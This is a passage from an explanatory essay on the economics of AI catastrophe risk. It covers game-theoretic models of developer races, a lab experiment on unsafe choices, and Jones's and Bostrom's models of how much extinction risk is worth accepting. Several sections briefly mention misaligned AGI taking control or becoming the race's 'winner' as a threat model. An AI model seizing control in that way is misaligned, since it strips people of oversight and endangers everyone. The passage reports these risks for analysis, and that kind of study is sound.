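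These answers concern decisions for everyone, whereas Grace's user decides for one person. Someone could refuse a 1% risk on behalf of humanity and still buy a service that adds a one-in-a-billion risk, just as the students used TikTok and wanted it gone. If so, public fear is more likely to show up in support for regulation than in lower sales. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), by an Australian campaign for safe AI, shows some sign of this. When respondents had to choose between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones, more than in the previous survey.

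### When "it will be built anyway" is true

Grace's other reason is that a person may expect the harm to happen whatever they do. An ordinary user is nearly always right to expect this. If one customer hires a human lawyer instead of using an AI one, the AI is still available to everyone else, and they will keep buying it. The expectation is more doubtful for a developer, because few companies can build the most capable systems, and they watch each other closely.

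The argument that someone else would build a dangerous technology anyway holds when many others can build the same thing, would do so about as soon and as dangerously, and would not change their plans if one developer stopped. Each of these conditions can fail. A rival may need another year, which people could use to find the system's faults. A leading company may also help its rivals by showing that something is possible or by publishing its methods, so the rival it uses as an excuse might be following its lead.

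The claim can also be self-fulfilling. Take again the invented builder that gains 2, would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and goes ahead because its rivals will deploy anyway. Suppose it has a single rival, which faces the same choice with the same numbers. If neither company deploys, there is no risk. If one does, the risk is 9%, and if both do, it is 10%.

A company that is sure its rival will deploy adds only 1% to the risk by deploying too, so it goes ahead. If it is sure its rival will hold back, deploying would add 9%, so it stops. Both companies can therefore deploy because each correctly expects the other to. Each then gains 2 but faces an expected loss of 10, whereas neither would have lost anything if they had trusted each other to stop.

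In this example, the excuse that a rival will deploy anyway holds only if the company is very sure of it. If the company puts the probability that its rival will deploy at s, its own expected loss from deploying is 9 − 8s, which is less than the gain of 2 only if s is above 87.5%. A company that gave its rival an 80% chance of deploying should still stop. That threshold is easier to reach with more rivals. If there are six, and each independently has a 30% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one will is about 88%, so the excuse holds even though each rival would probably have held back.

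To find out whether the excuse is self-fulfilling, one can ask developers whether they would stop if everyone else verifiably did. Those who would stop need a credible agreement. The others have a reason for building the technology other than the expectation that someone else will. Suppose the private gain in the example rises from 2 to 9.5. Each company now deploys even if its rival has stopped, because 9.5 is more than 9, but both end up worse off than if neither had deployed, because 9.5 is less than 10. A promise to stop would not last, since each company would gain by breaking it, so they would need an enforced rule.

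The social media experiment suggests that this harder situation is common. TikTok users still wanted $39 to quit after the other students had received an offer to do the same. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that helping users coordinate on using the apps less may not be enough. Some students would happily have lived without TikTok if everyone had to, but would not have quit just because others were quitting.

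Developers also use a stronger version of the excuse, saying that careless people will get ahead if careful ones stop. This makes building sound like a duty. Jacob Coxon described a similar argument among his former colleagues at Anthropic. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, replies that AI differs from an ordinary arms race, which one side can win, because the winner may be the AI itself. If so, a more careful builder helps only if the extra care is enough to keep the system under control.

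## How a race weakens the fear of a shared catastrophe

The excuse that a rival will build the technology anyway is strongest in a race, where arriving first is worth much more than arriving second and a cautious competitor can lose the prize. For example, suppose two companies can each deploy a risky technology. A company that deploys alone wins a prize worth 10, and if both deploy, each gets 5. If either deploys, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000. The risk is the same whether one company deploys or both do, so once either deploys, each faces an expected loss of 100, even if it held back itself.

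| | Rival deploys | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company deploys | 5 − 100 = −95 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Company waits | −100 | 0 |

If the rival deploys, the company loses 100 in expectation whatever it does, but it can gain 5 by deploying, so it deploys. If the rival waits, deploying would turn 0 into −90, so the company waits too. It is stable for both companies to deploy or for both to wait, because neither would gain by changing its choice alone. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

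Deploying makes sense only if the company thinks its rival is more than about 95% likely to deploy. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold would rise to 99.5%. If the rival is certain to deploy, waiting is never the better choice, however bad the catastrophe. But the worse the catastrophe, the surer the company must be that its rival will deploy before it makes sense to deploy too.

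### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of the AI race on this cancellation. Two players, such as the United States and China, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can. Tan calls whoever deploys first the leader and the other player the follower. Their payoffs are:

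Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Here V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of that value, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the leader's investment. The chance of safety grows with the time spent on safety research, but each extra month adds less than the one before.

A player deploys once leading pays better than following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines and drops out, so the player deploys when

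V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

The size of the catastrophe does not appear in this condition. It does appear if the player asks whether deploying is worthwhile in itself, which requires

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

With the numbers from the opening example (a 10% risk and a catastrophe cost of 1,000), an investment of 1 and nothing for the follower, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.1. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth more than 112. Between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, the region would stretch from 1.1 to 1,112, because a worse catastrophe raises the value at which deploying becomes worthwhile without changing when players deploy.

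Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that refrains from a first strike can expect the peace to continue, so he sets its payoff from waiting at about zero. A more destructive war then makes a first strike less attractive. Waiting doesn't keep his AI players safe in the same way, because the other side deploys. The contrast therefore depends on his assumption about the rival. If waiting also preserved the peace in the AI race, D would return to the formula and discourage those players from deploying.

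Fear of catastrophe can even speed players up, because a player who believes its own system would be safer than its rival's may see deploying first as a way to protect everyone. Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the gain from leading, equal to D times the difference between the two systems' chances of safety. A player who thinks its own system has an 8% risk of catastrophe and its rival's has a 10% risk would count a premium of 20, twice the prize in the opening example. Jacob Coxon's account of his former colleagues at Anthropic fits this reasoning. Both players can believe their own system is safer, although at most one can be right. The premium is largest for the players who fear catastrophe most.

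Tan proposes two ways to restore caution. One is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, so that it can't cancel out. Since nobody could collect damages after extinction, the player would deposit the money with an independent custodian beforehand and lose it by deploying without a safety certificate. Because the catastrophe hits both players, the deposit has to be 2 × D, or 2,000 in the example, to make the player wait as long as is best for both together. Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help.

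He may be asking for more money than his scheme needs. In his formula, a player loses the money only if the system turns out to be misaligned, but under the scheme he describes, a player loses it for deploying any system without a certificate. A guaranteed loss of 200 would deter a player as much as a 10% chance of losing 2,000.

The other remedy is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits from AGI. If the follower received half, nobody would gain by being first. Smaller shares help much less. In the example, giving the follower 25% raises the value at which players deploy from 1.1 to only 2.2. Deployment would be worthwhile for the two players together only at values above 223, and the follower's share would have to be 49.8% to keep them from deploying below that level.

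### When the danger makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND, reaches a more hopeful result. It also models two players, which RAND presents as the United States and China. According to Tan, cooperation on safe development becomes stable in this model once the risk from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first.

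The opening example behaves in the same way if the prize stays at 10 and the expected loss from a catastrophe varies:

| Expected loss to each if anyone deploys | Best reply if the rival waits | Best reply if the rival deploys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Deploy | Deploy | Both deploy and come out ahead |
| Between 5 and 10 | Deploy | Deploy | Both deploy, though both would do better if neither did |
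| Above 10 | Wait | Deploy | Either both deploy or both wait |

Economists call the middle case a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by deploying, whatever the other does. A larger danger turns it into a problem of trust, in which each player wants to wait if the other waits too.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND disagree with Tan about whether a player who waits can hope that the rival will wait too. In the RAND model the player can, because both choose before the race has begun. In Tan's model the race is already under way and a follower is by definition someone whose rival has deployed, so the follower takes the rival's acceleration as given and never compares deploying with a world in which nobody deploys.

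He also assumes that one player's waiting does not change when the rival deploys or how safe the rival's system is. Suppose waiting gave the rival more time for testing, and the risk fell from 10% to 9%. Waiting would then save each player 10 in expected losses, as much as the prize is worth. The cancellation is correct if nothing can influence the rival, but whether real rivals are like that is an empirical question.

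Competitors can also adjust to each other as they go. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Meanwhile, safety research advances at a steady rate of its own, and the firms share a risk of disaster. They find three possibilities:

- If the hazard is low, racing is stable and the firms can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown.
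- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The last result goes further than the opening example, where racing stays stable however bad the catastrophe is. This is probably because the companies in the example decide only once, whereas these firms can respond when a rival slows down. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. But tied firms following the pacing strategy pause only while their technology is not too far ahead of safety research, and beyond that point they race. If real companies behaved like this, an agreement to slow down would have to come early.

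In this model, companies that thought the danger was low would race, but if they agreed it was high, they would have a reason to slow down together. Better evidence about the risk could therefore change what they do, even while they compete.

Companies also need to know whether their rivals have really stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up first.

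### How much competitors know, and how many there are

A race can also make developers less careful with a system they would have built anyway. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, the teams differ in capability, and safety work lowers a team's score, which decides who wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk. A level of 1 rules out disaster, and a level of 0 guarantees a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

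Armstrong and his colleagues found that teams can create more danger when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. In one example, two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, and a team gains no more from a rival's victory than from a disaster. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster.

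If both teams know everything, the weaker team can hope to win only by abandoning safety, and the leader can stay ahead only if its level of safety is no higher than its lead. The average lead is a third, so the average risk rises to 67%. The danger is greatest in a close race, and the risk falls from 90% when the leader is ahead by 0.1 to 20% when it is ahead by 0.8.

Tan expects something similar if outsiders monitor AI development. A leader who can see that its rival is years behind has time for safety work, but a player who sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. *Racing to Ruin* supports monitoring because proof that a rival has stopped helps companies trust each other. That is compatible with Tan's concern, which is about rivals that are still racing and close to winning.

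In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives.

They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as the companies in the opening example chose −95 over −100. The critical level depends on the model's assumptions, so we can't tell from the model alone whether the AI industry has passed it.

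Policymakers would want to know which side of that number applies, because the same policy can have opposite effects on each side. For example, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of disaster on one side and lowers it on the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

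### How much of the speed comes from the prize

A racing company goes faster than would be best for the industry because it wants to win and ignores most of the danger it creates for others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure both effects. He models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable.

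In his main scenario, racing companies spend half their computing power this way, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. He takes the last two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the upper end of a range.

Gan then asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a company accepts it. He measures this by the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the industry-wide danger, which triples the required cut to 0.0075. Competition for the prize adds another 0.075, bringing the total to 0.0825, about 33 times the cut required under a common rule.

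Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two forces were absent:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| They do not compete for the prize, and each counts a third of the danger from its own research | 0.33% | 12% |
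| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The effects of competition and of the danger that companies ignore multiply each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes companies count all the danger, removing the competition afterwards closes only 39%. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the danger that companies ignore becomes the larger cause.

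These figures describe how an assumed race works and are not evidence that the prize drives real AI companies. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of competition that produces this share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition produces that share.

Unlike Tan's players, a company in this model reduces the total risk by slowing down. If one company cut its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a rule for all three companies would achieve. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

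Safety work has a limited effect if the race continues. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore predicts that the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

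If every company instead published its capability findings immediately, none of them could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use what they publish.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 of them finished. The participants played in anonymous pairs, each acting as a company in the race.

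In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

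Players who chose unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only those who won or tied could suffer it, and their risk rose the more often they had chosen unsafe development. For players who always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%, but they found no difference. In the 10% group, which they added later, participants chose unsafe development about 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two. A separate task that measured people's taste for gambling did not predict their choices in the race.

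The rewards explain part of this behaviour. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. Two who never chose it would average 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had much to gain if both played safe. But against a rival who took no risks, a single unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group that round carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

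The opponent's behaviour was the best predictor of what people did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had made one in the previous round. This resembles the opening example, where each company's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe development, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But this estimate was barely statistically significant, and only when the researchers controlled for each participant's first choice in the game. For participants who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent played safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, with more risk-taking by those who were ahead.

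The researchers looked for these patterns only after the data did not support their predictions, and they warn that the patterns do not prove cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen unsafe development without one.

Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, so the experiment can't show what people would do if their lives were at stake. Someone might accept a 90% risk of losing a few pounds and still refuse a 1% risk of death. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas Tan's argument concerns a disaster that hits everyone. Participants had a private reason to be careful that Tan's players lack, and they still made unsafe choices more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han did not test whether a shared risk would restrain people even less or lead them to take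 more care to avoid hurting others.

### Whether racing serves the racer

Supporters of an American race to AGI often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever China does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI first, so a country that declines to race can still develop AI at a more careful pace.

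They first argue that racing is more dangerous for the racer than its supporters admit. Misaligned AGI could take control, or a small group could use AGI to dominate the world. A country that feared losing might start a war to stop its rival. Rapid change could also cause a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each follow instructions. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one danger still has reason to worry about the others.

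They also doubt that the prize is as large as supporters think, because the first country to reach AGI may not be able to dominate the rest. In the opening example, a larger danger and a smaller prize turn the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of trust, where each side does best to wait if its rival waits.

Supporters of racing can reply that researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to align them, and that such systems could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research, and the delay would bring little benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this serious reply themselves, and Gan's model supports its logic. In the model, if time brought no progress on safety, racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. How much researchers can learn about safety from today's systems therefore matters to both sides.

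Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, which in effect accepts the cancellation argument for that case. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its opponent through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

American policy gives China some reason to expect a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

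If they are right about China, the United States does not face the certain opponent that would justify racing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, similarly argues that a ban on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests under some conditions, though it leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first partly because an American sprint to beat China could provoke China to race.

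## The view that some risk of extinction is worth taking

Even without a race, people might choose to accept some risk of extinction. A decision-maker who had no rivals, knew the true risk and cared about everyone would go ahead with a dangerous technology if its total benefit exceeded the expected loss. For AI, that would mean weighing an enormous benefit, such as making people fifty times richer or curing most diseases, against the risk of an enormous loss.

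In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this comparison with two models. Both leave out competition and have a planner decide on behalf of society.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

In the first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of use has a probability δ, called the hazard rate, of killing everyone. The planner chooses T, the number of years to use the AI. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that any survivors then stay at their new level of consumption forever.

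The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and consumption rises from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT). If u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year at consumption c, and death counts as zero, the planner wants to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Population size and the weight given to later years would multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

One more year of AI has a cost of δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It has a benefit of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which means when

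u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old, who may live another 40 years, at about $10 million. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or six times the average American's yearly consumption of about $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money does less for them and they have a better life to lose. The planner therefore uses the AI until people are so well off that another year of growth is no longer worth the danger.

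Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. If the hazard rate is 1%, the ratio of growth to hazard, g / δ, is 10, so the planner should keep using AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life then rises by 4 only when consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

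If the hazard rate is 2%, g / δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, at 6, so the planner never starts.

Economists describe how quickly extra money loses its value with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a hazard rate of 1%, higher values change the result dramatically:

| Risk aversion | Welfare from each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Accepted risk of extinction |
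|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | Half the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When each doubling of consumption adds only half as much welfare as the one before, people soon have nothing left to buy that is worth risking their lives for. Once they are only 57% richer, a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the slides for a talk, Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people instead need more years to enjoy what they already have. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If so, a developer and a customer could agree about how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about whether to go ahead with it.

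### Why longer lives matter more than riches

Jones's second model involves a single decision, whether to introduce the AI. Doing so kills everyone immediately with some probability, and otherwise everyone enjoys its benefits from then on. He doesn't have to guess the true risk, because he calculates the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still better than refusing.

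Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Jones discounts later welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births. With a risk aversion of 2, his formula gives these results, where a year at today's American consumption is worth 6 units of welfare:

| If the AI does not kill everyone | Total welfare | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
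| No AI | 325.0 | |
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half as many deaths each year | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption and half as many deaths each year | 466.7 | 30.4% |

Infinite wealth adds little because no amount of money can raise a person's welfare above 7 units a year. People already get 6, and ordinary growth would eventually bring them close to 7 anyway.

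Living longer has no such ceiling, because each added year is worth almost 7 units. Halving the death rate raises the discounted number of years ahead from 50 to about 67. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both take away years of life. In his slides, he says that a person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

Part of the gain comes from having more people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. In another of his examples, the number of births each year stays constant instead, and everyone's lifespan doubles. The population eventually doubles too, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

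These cutoffs fall within the range of current estimates of the danger. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, which is about the cutoff for faster growth alone. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is too high to justify the gamble for faster growth alone, but it could be low enough if AI also halved the death rate. Nate Soares's estimate of more than 50% exceeds every cutoff in the table.

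The 29% figure depends on the assumption that if a society refuses the AI, its death rate stays at 1% forever, as if ordinary medicine never improved and nobody ever built a safer system. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further, and only then make calculations like his.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, nevertheless argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that people now alive could gain from launching superintelligence even if it might well kill them. He reasons that about 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is not safe either. He compares launching it to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

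His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

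This is true for any x below 97%. If success raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cutoff would be 67%.

Bostrom told one critic that the simple model is meant to show only that a launch with a risk below 97% increases life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40 years, and he doubts that most people see it that way. For example, few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left.

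In a second model, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Every year of waiting reduces the danger, but 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch comes when another year of research would save no more people than would die while waiting. If the initial risk is 50%, Bostrom's formula gives the following delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
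|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Each year's fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes the risk from 50% to 45% after one year. Waiting is pointless when safety research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough when research reduces it very quickly. The longest delays come when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

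Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Discounting later years generally favours a longer wait, because centuries of extra life count for less. But if life after superintelligence would be far better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because people don't want to wait for the improvement. Valuing each additional year of life less than the one before also makes people more cautious, though it doesn't change the overall pattern.

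He also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system, since they can test it directly and use it in the research. He thinks they will solve the easier problems within a year or two. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Developers could use tests during the pause to decide whether to launch or keep working.

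This advice assumes that developers can pause when it matters most, which is doubtful in a race. Bostrom notes that nobody can say who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. A leading developer that paused alone would soon fall behind. He also warns that badly designed pauses could move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

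### People who are not yet born

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and including them can change the answer completely. Suppose that we value the survival of later generations as much as F extra years of life for each person now alive, and that these generations would do equally well with or without superintelligence. The cutoff then becomes

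1 − (40 + F) / (1,400 + F)

If F is 10,000 years, the cutoff falls from 97% to 12%. If F is 100,000 years, it falls to 1.3%.

Giving weight to later generations also makes waiting more attractive. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people now alive do best if they wait 9.4 years, which gives them an average of about 910 more years of life and leaves a 19% risk of extinction. If they waited 30 years, about half of them would die before the wait ended and the average would fall to 668 years, but the risk of extinction would be only 2%. Someone who cares a lot about humanity's future would probably choose the longer wait.

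Bostrom accepts that the future matters. In earlier work, he showed that even a very long delay could be best if it reduced existential risk. He has also told critics that he doesn't think ethics should consider only people now alive, and he treats those people's interests as one part of a more complex moral view.

A supporter of the gamble can also argue that later generations would benefit from AI. Jones finds that caring more about the future can lower or raise the cutoff. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discounting of the future to almost zero lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would benefit from living longer.

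The higher figure again assumes that if a society refuses AI today, it gives up longer lives forever. If it could get the same benefits from a safer system in 50 years, nearly all of those future people would still enjoy them, and caring about the future would be a reason to wait.

Refusing AI doesn't remove other dangers, so even someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival may do best to accept some risk from it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the risks that accumulate while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. Safety research could therefore backfire by encouraging such people to launch a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

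### People who did not agree to the gamble

A patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban.

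One possible reply is that a ban would also affect people who never agreed to it. Someone dying of cancer might want to take the risk, and a majority could stop them. This is a serious harm, but it doesn't give a company or government the right to decide for everyone without asking.

Noetel's survey of Australians suggests that many people would refuse even a small risk of extinction. Half of the respondents rejected a 1% risk in exchange for benefits that included 20 more years of life. Under Bostrom's simple model, a gain of 20 years would be worth a risk of up to 33%.

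Bostrom can reply that people sometimes misjudge their own interests. Häggström regards this as a kind of paternalism. He argues that Bostrom mostly considers how long and how well people live and leaves out much of what they want, such as a future for humanity. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since the old might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young might want to hurry to save their grandparents.

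No single level of acceptable risk suits everyone. Suppose that superintelligence, if it didn't kill everyone, would add 20 years to each life. Someone with 5 years left could expect to gain from a launch at any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left could expect to gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

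Poverty has a similar effect in Jones's first model. With a risk aversion of 2 and a hazard rate of 2%, the average American would refuse to use the AI at all, but a person who consumes half as much would want to use it for more than five years, accepting a 10% risk of extinction. An informed planner therefore has to choose whose interests count for more.

### Whether extinction is worse than the same number of deaths

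Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Jones points out that many people would not consider the two equally bad, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

People who care only about their own survival have no reason to treat a 10% chance of extinction differently from the certain death of a random 10% of people, because their own risk of dying is the same. Most other people probably do have a reason, since the survivors in the second case could rebuild and have children, whereas extinction would end every project and every family line.

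Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. In his simple model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would be better than no launch, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. A 96% chance of killing everyone gives the same average, and if it happened nobody would be left to carry on, so it seems at least as bad.

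When a critic raised a similar example, Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. People may also object to the unequal outcome, in which a few live for centuries and the rest die. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they also mean that life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide whether to launch.

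Häggström also accuses Bostrom of presenting his conclusions with a motte-and-bailey tactic, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that it should hurry if only people now alive count. The accusation seems too strong, because the paper's title refers to "existing people" and its introduction and conclusion both state the restriction. But Bostrom says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, so readers could easily take that comparison as his verdict on the whole question.

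Häggström fears that powerful people will read it that way. He names Dario Amodei, and his impression is that Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. He gives no evidence that the paper has influenced any company.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

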